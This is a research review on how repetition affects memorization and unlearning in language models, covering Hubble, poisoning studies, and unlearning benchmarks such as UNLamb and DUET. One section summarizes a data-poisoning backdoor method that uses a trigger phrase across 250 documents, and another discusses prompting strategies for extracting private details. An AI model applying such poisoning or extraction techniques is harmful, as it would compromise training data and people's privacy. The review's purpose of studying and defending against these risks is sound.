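Heavily repeated texts are often software licences, scripture or web boilerplate, which may be easy to learn for reasons other than repetition. Counting how often a text appears in existing training data can't fully separate the effect of repetition from these other reasons. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) solved this problem by randomly choosing how often each text would appear.

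Hubble is a set of openly released models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each combination comes in two versions, a standard one trained only on the web text and a "perturbed" one also trained on inserted texts. These texts include passages from books and Wikipedia, invented biographies, court records, chat logs and benchmark questions. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times (smaller collections used only some of these counts). Before training, they removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the insertions, so that the counts would be accurate. The inserted copies made up 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger one.

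The texts that were never inserted serve as a control, because they come from the same sources as the inserted texts and differ from them only by chance. If a model responds differently to the inserted texts, the insertions must be the cause.

One way to look for such a difference is membership inference, which tries to tell whether a text was in the training data. The simplest test uses the model's loss, on the assumption that a model predicts familiar text better. Its score, known as AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen training text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen unseen one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Wei and colleagues report these scores for the models trained on 500 billion tokens:

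| Copies | 8B, book passages | 8B, biographies | 1B, book passages | 1B, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With one copy of a book passage, the test does barely better than chance. With 64 copies, it is almost perfect for the larger model but not for the smaller one. The smaller model needs about four times as many copies as the larger one to reach the same score.

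A model that scores near chance may still have stored something. The perturbed models trained on 100 billion tokens answered questions from three benchmarks more accurately after seeing each question once. The number of copies at which memorization seems to begin also depends on the measure. The 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens had a measurably lower loss on Wikipedia passages after 4 copies, but it started to recite them only at 16 copies.

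### Getting personal details out

The invented biographies are Hubble's closest equivalent to private facts. Each gives a person's nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and a long random identifier. Wei and colleagues asked the models either to choose the right detail from 10 to 15 candidates or to generate it, and they varied how much of the biography the prompt contained.

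After only 16 copies of a person's biography, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens got close to 100 percent of the details right when the prompt contained most of the biography. Hubble therefore supplies the rare but well-learned facts that the usual test sets lack, though accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained just the person's name.

Some details were also easier to extract than others, even though every detail in a biography appeared equally often. The models could reconstruct email addresses from any of the prompts. They could produce the random identifier when given all the text that preceded it, but never from the name alone, which they followed with a generic statement about the person. The same might be true of a phone number, which is also an arbitrary string. Experimenters who prompted with only the name could then wrongly conclude that an intervention had removed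 the number, when the model would not have produced it from that prompt even before the intervention.

Models can answer some questions correctly without having memorized the answer. Even the standard models, which had never seen the biographies, could often guess a person's nationality from their name. The random identifier is a cleaner test of memorization because models have nothing to guess it from.

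### Corpus size and timing

The same texts were inserted the same number of times into the training data of the 100-billion-token and 500-billion-token models. But on nearly every task, additional copies increased memorization less in the models trained on more text. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, and they recommend diluting sensitive data by training on more text.

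The evidence for dilution is good, but it doesn't show that the ratio alone determines memorization. If the ratio alone mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens should have the same effect as 80 copies in 500 billion, but Hubble has no group with 80 copies to test this. A larger corpus also puts more training steps between copies, which gives the model more time to forget, so dilution and forgetting may be the same effect.

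Hubble provides direct evidence of forgetting. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models, confining the insertions to one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization of them. When they all came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model trained on the same copies spread evenly throughout. In checkpoints saved during training, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose while the copies were being inserted, peaked at the last one and then decayed.

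A repetition count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when in training the copies appeared. A model can retain less of a text repeated 256 times early in training than of one repeated far fewer times late in training, and a count taken from the finished corpus doesn't distinguish the two cases. This is another reason for caution about TOFU, whose facts all appear at the end of training.

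### Rewording and fame

The repeated texts in the training data for Hubble's main models were exact copies. To test paraphrases, Wei and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to rewrite the biographies so that every copy was worded differently but kept all the details. They then trained a 1B and an 8B model, each on 100 billion tokens that included these paraphrases.

Exact copies worked better on some tests and rewritten copies on others. Given the rest of the original biography, the 8B model chose the missing detail correctly 100 percent of the time after training on exact copies and 89 percent after training on rewritten ones. Given only the name, it did better after training on rewritten copies, at least for biographies that appeared many times. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that varied wording makes facts easier to retrieve with new questions. But the 1B model couldn't generate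 details after training on rewritten biographies, and training on rewritten questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, left both models at chance on the original questions.

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in fine-tuning. It described invented events both in structured lists of facts and in varied documents such as news articles and blog posts. The lists contained less text, so the models went through them more often, but the lists still improved the models' answers to questions least. When invented text made up half or all of the training data, instead of 5 percent, the models seemed to learn the wording without learning to use the facts.

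This suggests that the risk to private facts depends on how they are repeated. If many sites have copied a contact page word for word, an attacker may be able to extract the details by prompting the model with the start of the page. The attacker may need only a name if the same details appear in differently worded articles. A test of whether the details have been removed should try both kinds of prompt.

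Fame is hard to separate from repetition because people copy famous texts more. Hubble separates the two by repeating passages from popular and unpopular books the same numbers of times. The popular books each had more than 5,000 downloads from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and the unpopular ones had fewer than 100. Wei and colleagues expected the models to memorize popular books better, since other web pages discuss them. The 1B model showed no noticeable difference, and the 8B model showed only a slight one. Fame therefore seems to have little effect on how well models memorize exact wording when the number of copies is fixed. It may matter more for facts about the books, because other web pages can repeat a fact without repeating the passage.

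In ordinary corpora, it is almost impossible to separate the effect of repetition from the effects of other traits that make a text famous. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, looked up exact counts for short sentences, mostly from six well-known novels, in the training data of the OLMo-2 and Pythia models. For OLMo-2 1B, a loss test scored 0.66 on sentences with 1 to 9 copies and 0.57 on those with 100 to 999, so the score didn't rise with more copies. The test scored 0.83 on a dozen famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, but both corpora contain those lines many times, so this result can't show whether repetition or something else about the lines raised the score.

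Below that level, a sentence's frequency often differs between the two corpora, so Nik Khah could compare how well a model from each family predicted it. Among sentences from the same book, the model with more exposure to a sentence predicted it slightly better. The correlation was only about −0.08, which means exposure explained less than 1 percent of the variation.

Accounting for model size and corpus size closes much of the gap with Hubble, where 64 copies were enough for almost perfect detection. That score came from Hubble's 8B model, and its 1B model is a fairer comparison. OLMo-2 1B also trained on about 4 trillion tokens, eight times as many as the larger Hubble corpus. If copies per token matter rather than total copies, 100 to 999 copies in OLMo-2's training data correspond to about 12 to 125 in Hubble. Over that range, the Hubble 1B model's score on book passages rises from roughly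 0.55 to somewhere above 0.73. The famous lines correspond to about 150 copies, and their score of 0.83 also falls between Hubble's values for 64 and 256.

The match is suggestive but may be partly coincidence. Hubble's book passages are 1,000 characters long, whereas Nik Khah's sentences have 10 to 16 words. In addition, most of Nik Khah's unseen sentences were real sentences with one word changed. The models' preference for the author's word was about as strong whether the original appeared in training once or a hundred times, and that preference would raise the score even without memorization.

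Nik Khah's project began as an attempt to detect whether a model had trained on a text by measuring how much the text resisted unlearning. With gradient ascent on OLMo-2 1B, a sentence's resistance gave no information beyond its loss before unlearning. This result fits the gradient argument, but the test was small and compared sentences the model had seen in training with ones it had not, rather than common sentences with rare ones.

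### Does the share or the number of copies matter?

Work on data poisoning seems to contradict Hubble's result on dilution. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in the training data to give the model a hidden behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for larger models. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

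The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens but 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, so the attack did not require a fixed share of the data.

This may be partly because model size and corpus size grew together. Hubble's 8B model needed about a quarter as many copies of a book passage as the 1B model to reach the same detection score. A larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples could therefore offset much of the dilution from its larger corpus. Souly and colleagues mention a version of this possibility.

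But it can't be the whole explanation, because the attack worked about equally well when they kept the model the same and varied the amount of clean text, training the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also had little effect on the attack.

The way they measured success could have hidden some dilution. By the end of training, the trigger made the model's text more than four times as unpredictable as the threshold for success required, so a weakened attack would still have passed. They also tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents in these pretraining runs, and would have seen the same pattern of successes and failures if the number required had risen from 120 to 240 as the corpus grew. The "near-constant" result therefore rules out a twentyfold increase in the number required, but is compatible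 with a doubling.

The two studies also involve learning different things. To recite a Hubble biography, a model must store details about one person and keep them separate from details about thousands of others. The poisoned model has to learn a single rule, that gibberish follows the trigger, and it gets 250 different examples. The gibberish is random in each document, so the model doesn't need to remember any of it. Ordinary text may also interfere less with such a rule, since it rarely if ever contains the trigger, though neither study tests this.

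The two agree on timing. Souly and colleagues implanted a different behaviour, switching from English to German, and it slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text alone. So the poisoning result doesn't show that models keep whatever appears 250 times in their training data.

A phone number copied across a few web pages is more like a Hubble biography than a trigger, so dilution probably protects it to some extent. But developers tend to enlarge models and corpora together, and the larger model may undo some of that protection. It is less clear whether dilution protects a private fact that many pages state in different words, because the model learns the same thing from many different texts, as it does with the poisoned documents. Wei and colleagues trained models on reworded biographies only with the 100-billion-token corpus, so Hubble doesn't show whether a larger corpus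 dilutes such facts as it does exact copies.

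## Unlearning when the repetition count is known

The fact that models recite repeated text more easily doesn't prove that repeated text is harder to remove. Testing this requires making a model unlearn similar facts that it saw different numbers of times. Krishnan and colleagues did this with invented biographies and then with real facts, and both times they found frequent knowledge harder to unlearn. This is the most direct evidence on the question, but even the facts they treated as rare were fairly common.

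### Biographies repeated ten times as often

Krishnan and colleagues invented 10,000 people, gave each a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city, and wrote 60,000 matching question-answer pairs. Half of the people formed the retain group. The rest were split about equally into a high-count group, a low-count group, and a utility group for measuring collateral damage. Biographies in the high-count group appeared ten times as often, with varied wording. The researchers trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, from scratch on all the biographies but only the retain group's question-answer pairs, so the models had to use the biographies to answer questions about anyone else.

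By the end of training, the models scored about 80 percent on the unseen questions for every group. They had learned the high-count group faster, but the difference in scores had almost disappeared, so poor learning of the low-count group can't explain a gap that appeared later.

The experimenters then made the models unlearn one attribute at a time, such as the employer of everyone in a group. They trained only on the questions, not the biographies. They then tested the models with the questions and with biographies cut off just before the attribute.

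After gradient ascent on the smallest model, question scores fell below 20 percent for both groups, along similar curves. But when the model completed biographies, it kept about 20 points more of the high-count group's details than of the low-count group's, a difference that testing only with questions would have missed. The pattern was similar for other attributes, for the larger models and for SimNPO.

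The gradient argument predicts that facts with the same starting probability become less likely at the same rate, and the question scores fit that prediction. It predicts less about the biographies, where any forgetting is a side effect. Making "Microsoft" less likely after a question about someone's employer also makes it somewhat less likely in the middle of that person's biography, but the completion changes only when another employer becomes more likely than Microsoft. Ten times the exposure probably gave the right answer a larger margin over other answers, which the same side effect was too small to close. ROUGE-L can't confirm this because it scores only the completion, which is the same whether the margin is narrow or wide.

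Refusal training had no such side effect. The models learned to answer the questions with "I don't know", but their biography completion never fell below 98 percent for either group. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models memorized the refusal, a phrase they had never seen in pretraining. The method removed almost nothing, so frequency made no difference.

Some of the apparent forgetting under gradient ascent was also general damage to the models' ability to answer questions about people. Question scores dropped by 25 percent even for the utility group, which was not an unlearning target, while biography completion for that group dropped by only 10 percent.

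### Capitals, authors and trivia in OLMo-7B

For the second experiment, Krishnan and colleagues used a version of OLMo-7B that its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They collected questions about capitals and book authors, added facts from zsRE, and sorted each collection by co-occurrence count in Dolma. They unlearned either the high-count or the low-count group and used the medium-count group as the retain set. The last column below is the ratio of the two medians.

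| Facts | Low group, range | Low group, median | High group, median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 1 to 44,341 | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| zsRE | 210 to 239 | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Book authors | 101 to 152 | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

One test used reworded versions of the questions. The other showed the model some worked examples, then a question and its correct answer, and compared the probabilities the model gave to "True" and "False" as the next word.

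For the same loss of general ability, scores on both tests fell further for low-count facts than for high-count facts. The model either kept generating the high-count facts or stopped generating them while its true/false score stayed at 99 percent or more. A model could thus stop naming Beijing as the capital of China but still label "Beijing" as correct.

The evidence is weaker for book authors, the group with the smallest difference in counts. According to the paper's chart captions, the model forgot low-count authors faster only in generated answers with gradient ascent, only in true/false judgements with refusal training, and in neither with SimNPO. While looking for good settings, the experimenters also saw the model collapse more often than forget effectively.

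The OLMo results suggest that the size of the initial push is not the whole explanation. Refusal training still removed the low-count capitals and zsRE facts faster, but it should have removed the frequent facts faster if the initial push alone determined the speed.

SimNPO is a less independent check than it looks, because Krishnan and colleagues set *β* to 0.1 for the biographies, capitals and zsRE facts, which makes it behave much like gradient ascent. At that value, answers with probabilities of 0.09 and 0.001 get weights of 0.88 and 0.67, compared with 0.17 and 0.002 in the earlier example, where *β* was 1. They used *β* = 1 only for book authors, where there is no gap according to the caption. This fits the prediction that a loss aimed at the remaining knowledge should narrow the gap, but the smaller difference in counts would also narrow it.

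Frequent facts also differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency. The high-count zsRE group includes the fact that Libya is in Africa, which a model could infer from many passages about North African politics or geography. The low-count group includes the publisher of *Pac-Man Pinball Advance*, which few other facts imply. The invented biographies avoid this problem because their attributes are random, so they are better evidence that repetition itself matters.

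### Why the tests disagree

To generate "Beijing" after the question, the model has to rank it above every alternative, and gradient ascent trains against that ranking. In the true/false test, the prompt already contains "Beijing", and the model only has to prefer one of two words that the unlearning never targeted. A weak association between China and Beijing may be enough to answer correctly.

Tests of general ability showed the same split between generated answers and probabilities. OLMo became worse at answering unrelated questions, particularly without worked examples, but kept its scores on short versions of MMLU and HellaSwag, which compare the probabilities of given options. Testing only generated answers can therefore overstate how much knowledge an intervention removed, while the damage to other abilities can be understated if only probabilities are tested.

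Krishnan and colleagues report that this problem gets worse as models grow. They found this in the GPT-2 models, which were tested with questions and biographies rather than true/false judgements. In larger models, unlearning suppressed the answers to questions more effectively but left more of the biography completions intact. A larger model may have more capacity to change only how it responds to the questions, without disturbing the knowledge behind them.

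The larger models may have kept more partly because the intervention changed them less. The experimenters used a learning rate of 0.0002 for the two smaller models and 0.00008 for the two larger ones, with slightly more weight on the retain loss.

### How rare the rare facts were

The low-count biographies were rare only compared with the high-count ones. Training ran for 100 epochs, so the models saw each of these people at least 100 times. The low-count group is therefore close to what Allen-Zhu and Li call rare knowledge, and the high-count group is close to their 1,000 exposures. The models also had enough capacity. By Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, facts about 10,000 people should take up well under a million bits, and even the smallest model could hold about 20 million.

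In OLMo, the experimenters took the 100 most frequent facts from the low groups for zsRE and book authors, so none of those facts has a count below 101. The capitals have counts as low as 1, but the paper reports a combined result for the whole group, and half of the group has counts above 4,897. Neither experiment shows what happens when someone unlearns a fact that the model saw once or twice.

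In both experiments, changing how often the model had seen the target also changed how common the target was relative to the retain set. The high-count biographies appeared ten times as often as those in the retain group, while the low-count ones appeared equally often. In OLMo, the retain facts were less frequent than the high-count targets and more frequent than the low-count ones. A fact may be easy to remove when it is rare, or it may only need to be rarer than the knowledge the developer wants to protect. Both explanations predict that a phone number on a single web page would be easy to remove.

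### Removing texts that appeared 256 times

Hubble, the suite of models with randomly inserted texts, should be a better place to test this, because it includes counts as low as one. So far, Wei and colleagues have used it to test unlearning only at the highest count, 256. For the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens, they selected the biographies and the passages from unpopular books that had appeared that many times. Half of each group became the forget set, and the other half served as near neighbours that unlearning was supposed to leave intact.

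The goal was a model that behaved on the forget set like the standard model, which never saw the insertions, and on everything else like the model before unlearning. Three methods were tried over a range of settings: RMU and representation rerouting, which both work on internal representations, and SatImp, which weights some tokens more heavily than others in the loss. The retain set was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

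None of the three methods (SatImp, RMU and representation rerouting) reached the goal, though SatImp came closest. All three made the model worse on the forget set, as intended, but also on the near neighbours and on similar texts that had never been in the training data. Using the near neighbours as the retain set didn't solve the problem.

The damage to unseen texts helps explain the failure. Hubble's invented biographies all follow one template, and training on them also made the model better at predicting new biographies. An unlearning method can make 100 biographies less likely by damaging the model's ability to predict the template, which is probably easier than finding and removing each person's details. TOFU might show this problem less clearly if its retain questions differed more from its forget questions, but real unlearning requests will often concern one entry among thousands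 in the same format.

Every target had 256 copies, so the test can't show whether fewer copies would make removal cleaner. At one copy, there may be little to remove. Biographies with four copies left a weak trace, so unlearning them would test whether a method can stop at the right point. A method that goes too far would make the text less likely than if the model had never seen it.

Comparing 16 and 256 copies would test the effect of frequency more directly. Since 16 copies were enough for the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens to complete the biographies almost perfectly, experimenters could unlearn two groups of biographies that the model appears to have learned about equally well, even though one group was repeated sixteen times as often in training.

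An older experiment did include examples with a single copy. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* (Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) used a translation model with 220 million parameters and repeated forget sets 1, 10 and 100 times. It grouped the examples by how strongly the model had memorized them and reports that unlearning the more memorized ones did more damage to the model's overall performance. If that holds for rare facts, removing a text with a single copy could still damage performance when the model has memorized it well.

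Baluta and colleagues also compared ordinary sentence pairs with text unlike the rest of the training data. The unusual text took more steps to unlearn, but removing it did the model almost no harm. Unlearning ordinary sentences soon made the translations worse and caused the model to forget similar sentences in its training data. A phone number is more like the unusual text, so removing one could be slow but harmless. However, this was a small translation model, and unlearning Hubble's biographies did cause damage, even though they also contain arbitrary details.

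### Averages can hide what remains

A forget set usually contains items that the model has memorized to different degrees. *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* (Bărbulescu and Triantafillou, 2024) showed the possible effects of tracking only average memorization. It measured the memorization of each text as the share of its tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. The usual practice was to run gradient ascent until the forget set's average score matched that of unseen text, about 33 percent for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters.

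They applied this rule to 32 easily extracted passages from the Pile. When the average score reached the target, five passages still scored above 60 percent, while eight had fallen below 10 percent. A score that is too high leaves a passage open to extraction, and one that is too low can also expose it, since an unusually bad prediction suggests that someone removed the text.

Their remedy, selective gradient ascent, trains only on passages whose memorization score is still above a limit and updates the list after every epoch. Once no passage exceeds the limit, it continues with the most memorized ones until the average score is low enough. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, ordinary gradient ascent left an average of 7.0 passages out of 16 with scores below 15 or above 60 percent, compared with 0.8 for the selective version. With either version, the smallest model lost about 80 percent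 of its score on dialogue tasks.

One would expect this if weakly memorized items dominate the combined gradient and keep falling after they should have stopped. But Bărbulescu and Triantafillou didn't sort the passages by repetition count, and all of them were easy to extract, so the experiment is about how strongly passages were memorized, not why. The lesson for a forget set that mixes famous facts with private ones is to check each item.

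*Scrub It Out!* (2025) more closely tests the rare facts that matter for privacy, which are well memorized. It collected real email addresses, IP addresses and access keys that code-writing models had memorized in pretraining. Its method applies gradient ascent to the secret alone and ordinary training to the surrounding code. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this reduced memorization scores by 94 percent and left performance on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, almost unchanged. Plain gradient ascent kept only 71 percent of HumanEval performance.

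This result looks much better than Hubble's, but the tests differ. HumanEval measures general programming skill, so it wouldn't show whether the model had also forgotten other people's keys. The experiment also compared secrets by number of copies. The count affected how useful the models remained after unlearning, but even the secrets in the least repeated group had 5 to 10 copies each.

### Wording and neighbouring facts

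Private details may appear in training data in one wording or several, and either alone or next to facts the model should keep. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* tested the effects of both differences by fine-tuning models on facts about invented people, including the fictional authors in TOFU. Each fact appeared in either one wording or three. The paper then used gradient ascent or task vectors to unlearn some of the facts. The task-vector method overfits a copy of the model on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights.

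Unlearning became harder when only the facts in the forget set had three wordings each, and easier when only those in the retain set did. It worked better when every fact had three wordings than when every fact had one. According to the paper, varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more structured way, which makes them easier to target.

Three wordings also mean three training texts instead of one, so the experiment doesn't fully separate variety from repetition. It still bears on the ambiguity in Krishnan and colleagues' experiments, because unlearning became harder when the model saw more texts about only the targets, but not when it saw more texts about everything. How often the target appears relative to the retain set therefore seems to matter, perhaps more than the target's own count.

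Neighbouring facts had a larger effect. In another version, each training text was a paragraph with several facts about a person, and the experimenters tried to remove only one or a few. In almost every case, the models lost the facts they were supposed to keep about as fast as the targets. Removing everything in a paragraph worked better, and so did removing single facts when each had its own sentence. This suggests that removing a whole contact page would be easier than removing a phone number from it and keeping the person's job title.

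These facts were all learned in fine-tuning, and *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* gives a reason why that may be a special case. The model from before fine-tuning lacks the fact but has all its pretraining knowledge, so some change to the weights removes the fact without harming that knowledge. For a fact learned in pretraining, there is no such earlier model, and under the paper's assumptions removal always does some damage. This fits the paper's finding that pretraining knowledge fades more slowly, although the gap was smaller when averaged over eight unlearning methods, because some of them barely worked or destroyed the model.

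Developers who save checkpoints during pretraining may be able to use them much like an earlier model, and a low repetition count should help. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) tested an unlearning method that uses old checkpoints. It trained a small Llama model on TOFU, then on about 20 million tokens of web text, then on TOFU again. The method came close to the ideal result with checkpoints from before the first exposure to TOFU and did consistently worse with later ones.

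If *k* copies of a text fall at random points in training, the first comes on average after a fraction 1/(*k* + 1) of it. For a page that appears once, checkpoints from about the first half of training are therefore clean, meaning they were saved before the model was trained on the page. With 256 copies, the first appears on average after only 0.4 percent of training, when the model has learned almost nothing. This advantage for rare text doesn't depend on the model having memorized it weakly, but the experiment used one small model and a fine-tuning dataset, so it is only weak evidence about pretraining.

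### Predicting which items will resist

A developer could adjust the intervention to each item if it could measure in advance how hard each item is to remove. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a score called memory removal difficulty, which is based on how much the probability of a text changes when small random changes are made to the model's weights. If the probability hardly changes, the text should be hard to unlearn.

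Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, look instead at circuits, the connections between a model's components that a particular prediction depends on. They find one circuit for a group of items that were easy to unlearn and another for a group that resisted. The score for a new item depends on the similarity of its circuit to the easy one, $s_E$, and to the hard one, $s_H$:

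$$\text{CUD} = \frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)}$$

An item with similarities of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.4 to the hard one scores 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, so it should be fairly easy to remove. On TOFU, four unlearning methods averaged 57.8 points for effectiveness on the default forget set, 61.1 on a set chosen to be easy and 43.7 on a set chosen to be hard. Unlearning the hard set also caused more collateral damage.

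The score is only partly an advance prediction, because finding the two reference circuits requires trial runs of unlearning on the forget set. But TOFU repeats all its facts equally, so the result still shows that items can differ greatly in how hard they are to unlearn at the same repetition count.

It is unclear whether either score would reflect the effect of repetition. Both are supposed to rise with difficulty, but across TOFU, Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of −0.27 between their score and the difficulty implied by the weight-perturbation test. Items that score as harder on one therefore tend, if anything, to score as slightly easier on the other.

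## Unlearning real facts sorted by popularity

Krishnan and colleagues counted how often facts appeared in OLMo's training data, but outsiders can't do this for most models. UNLamb and DUET, two test sets from 2026, instead sort real facts by their popularity on Wikipedia. The papers that introduced these test sets both conclude that popular facts are harder to unlearn than rare ones. Their measurements support this conclusion for some models and methods but contradict it for others, and the results depend heavily on whether the experimenters first fine-tuned the model on the facts.

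### Rare and popular questions in UNLamb

In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built UNLamb from 11,600 questions in PopQA, a collection of questions about Wikidata facts. They ranked the questions by the average monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. They used the bottom 5, 10 or 15 percent as the rare forget set, the same share from the top as the popular forget set, and the questions in between as the retain set. Within the retain set, they also tracked questions that shared a subject or an answer with the forget set.

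Before unlearning, they fine-tuned each model on all 11,600 questions for five epochs. The models were LLaMA-3 versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 7B. Both the fine-tuning and the unlearning used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for the 10 percent sets, with the forget set's score first in each cell and the retain set's second.

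| | LLaMA 8B, rare | LLaMA 8B, popular | Gemma 7B, rare | Gemma 7B, popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.97 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.91 / 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.19 / 0.41 | 0.25 / 0.40 | 0.85 / 0.50 |
| Gradient difference | 0.85 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.32 / 0.47 | 0.89 / 0.51 |
| NPO | 0.76 / 0.94 | 0.41 / 0.83 | 0.32 / 0.46 | 0.87 / 0.51 |
| RMU | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.88 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.38 | 0.74 / 0.32 |

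In Gemma, popular facts were harder to remove. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO barely affected them and did not damage the retained facts, while the same settings lowered the score on rare facts by 30 to 46 percent.

On LLaMA, gradient ascent and NPO removed popular facts much faster than rare ones. Gradient difference and RMU did the reverse, although RMU hardly removed anything selectively, since it lowered the retain score more than the forget score in both cases. Gemma and LLaMA showed opposite patterns for gradient ascent and NPO, even though Borisiuk and colleagues write that the Gemma results corroborate the LLaMA results.

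The paper also states that popular facts consistently need more aggressive settings, but its LLaMA results for the 15 percent sets suggest otherwise. At the lowest learning rate, gradient ascent cut the score on popular facts from 0.999 to 0.499 and left the score on rare facts at 0.941.

Unlearning popular facts did cause more collateral damage in LLaMA than unlearning rare ones. Gradient ascent on the popular set cut the retain score by more than half, to 0.41, while the same treatment of the rare set left it at 0.87. Scores on other questions about the same subjects were even lower, at 0.32 for the popular set and 0.84 for the rare set. General benchmarks showed almost none of this damage. MMLU accuracy fell only from 67.0 to 65.9 percent after the popular set was unlearned.

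Some of the extra damage from unlearning popular facts occurs because the model forgets more of them. With NPO, the score on popular facts fell by 0.59 and the retain score by 0.16. For rare facts, the drops were 0.21 and 0.05. In both cases, the retain score fell by about 0.26 points for each point lost on the facts being unlearned. With gradient difference, at a middle learning rate on the 15 percent sets, this ratio was about 0.54 for both groups.

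Pure gradient ascent on the 10 percent sets is an exception, at 0.72 for popular facts and 0.36 for rare ones. But the gentler run on the 15 percent set halved the score on popular facts with a ratio of only 0.30, so the 10 percent run may just have gone on too long for the popular facts. These experiments all used a single random seed, so small differences between groups could be noise.

### Teaching the rare facts first

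Before fine-tuning, the 8B model had a ROUGE-L score of 0.536 on the 15 percent of questions with the most popular subjects and 0.051 on the 15 percent with the least popular ones, so it knew hardly any of the "rare" facts. Even 0.051 may overstate its knowledge, because a wrong answer scores above zero if it shares a word with the right one.

Five epochs of fine-tuning raised both scores to nearly 1. The rare questions in UNLamb are therefore very similar to TOFU, because the model learns almost all of the facts in fine-tuning. The model knew some of the popular facts from pretraining and learned the rest in fine-tuning. Only part of the popular set and almost none of the rare set fits Borisiuk and colleagues' description of the benchmark as a test of knowledge that models acquired naturally.

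The two groups therefore differ both in popularity and in the stage of training at which the model learned the facts. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* found that fine-tuned knowledge fades faster than pretraining knowledge. If that applied here, the rare facts should have faded first even if popularity had no effect. They did in Gemma, but not in LLaMA under gradient ascent or NPO, so neither popularity nor training stage explains the results in both models.

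The Gemma result has another possible explanation. Fine-tuning raised Gemma's score to 0.91 on popular facts but only to 0.46 on rare ones, so the model was probably less confident about the rare facts it did know. Gradient ascent and NPO initially make larger updates on less confident answers, and two epochs may have been too short for the popular facts to be forgotten to the same degree. In LLaMA, both groups started close to a perfect score. This makes a large difference in starting confidence less likely but doesn't rule it out, since ROUGE-L scores only the answer the model outputs.

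The smaller LLaMA models don't help settle the question. Even after fine-tuning, the 1B and 3B models scored only 0.16 and 0.21 on the rare 10 percent, so they had little to unlearn. The paper's claim that the effect of popularity grows with model size is therefore based on comparing a model that had learned the rare facts with two that mostly hadn't.

A fairer test would use only facts that the original model could already answer. DUET comes closer to this.

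### Pretrained and fine-tuned versions in DUET

DUET, which some versions of its abstract call DUAL, comes from much the same team. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) started with 57,000 Wikidata facts on 25 themes. They kept 28,600 for which LLaMA-3.1-8B, before any fine-tuning, gave an answer similar enough to the right one. They ranked the facts by the sum of the Wikipedia link counts for the subject and the answer.

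They then compared two versions of the model. One was the pretrained model as Meta released it, and the other had extra fine-tuning on all 28,600 facts. The main experiments used only facts about cities. Each forget set held 482 of them, the bottom or top 5 percent by popularity, and the retain set held another 500. A second language model, from DeepSeek, judged whether the answers agreed with the reference answers. These are the scores before and after two epochs of gradient ascent:

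| Model | Forget set | Forget score, ROUGE-L | Forget score, judged accuracy | Retain score, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Rare | 0.691 → 0.476 | 0.584 → 0.368 | 0.871 → 0.717 |
| Pretrained | Popular | 0.766 → 0.918 | 0.915 → 0.804 | 0.871 → 0.864 |
| Fine-tuned | Rare | 0.987 → 0.350 | 0.773 → 0.507 | 0.990 → 0.931 |
| Fine-tuned | Popular | 0.935 → 0.206 | 0.862 → 0.261 | 0.990 → 0.733 |

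The filter worked only partly. The judge accepted 58 percent of the pretrained model's answers to the rare questions, against 92 percent for the popular ones. The filter may also favour rare facts that a model can guess. The rare facts in the full dataset include that cowpunk is a subclass of punk music and that Thomas Bramwell Welch founded Welch's, and a model could get close to either without having memorized much.

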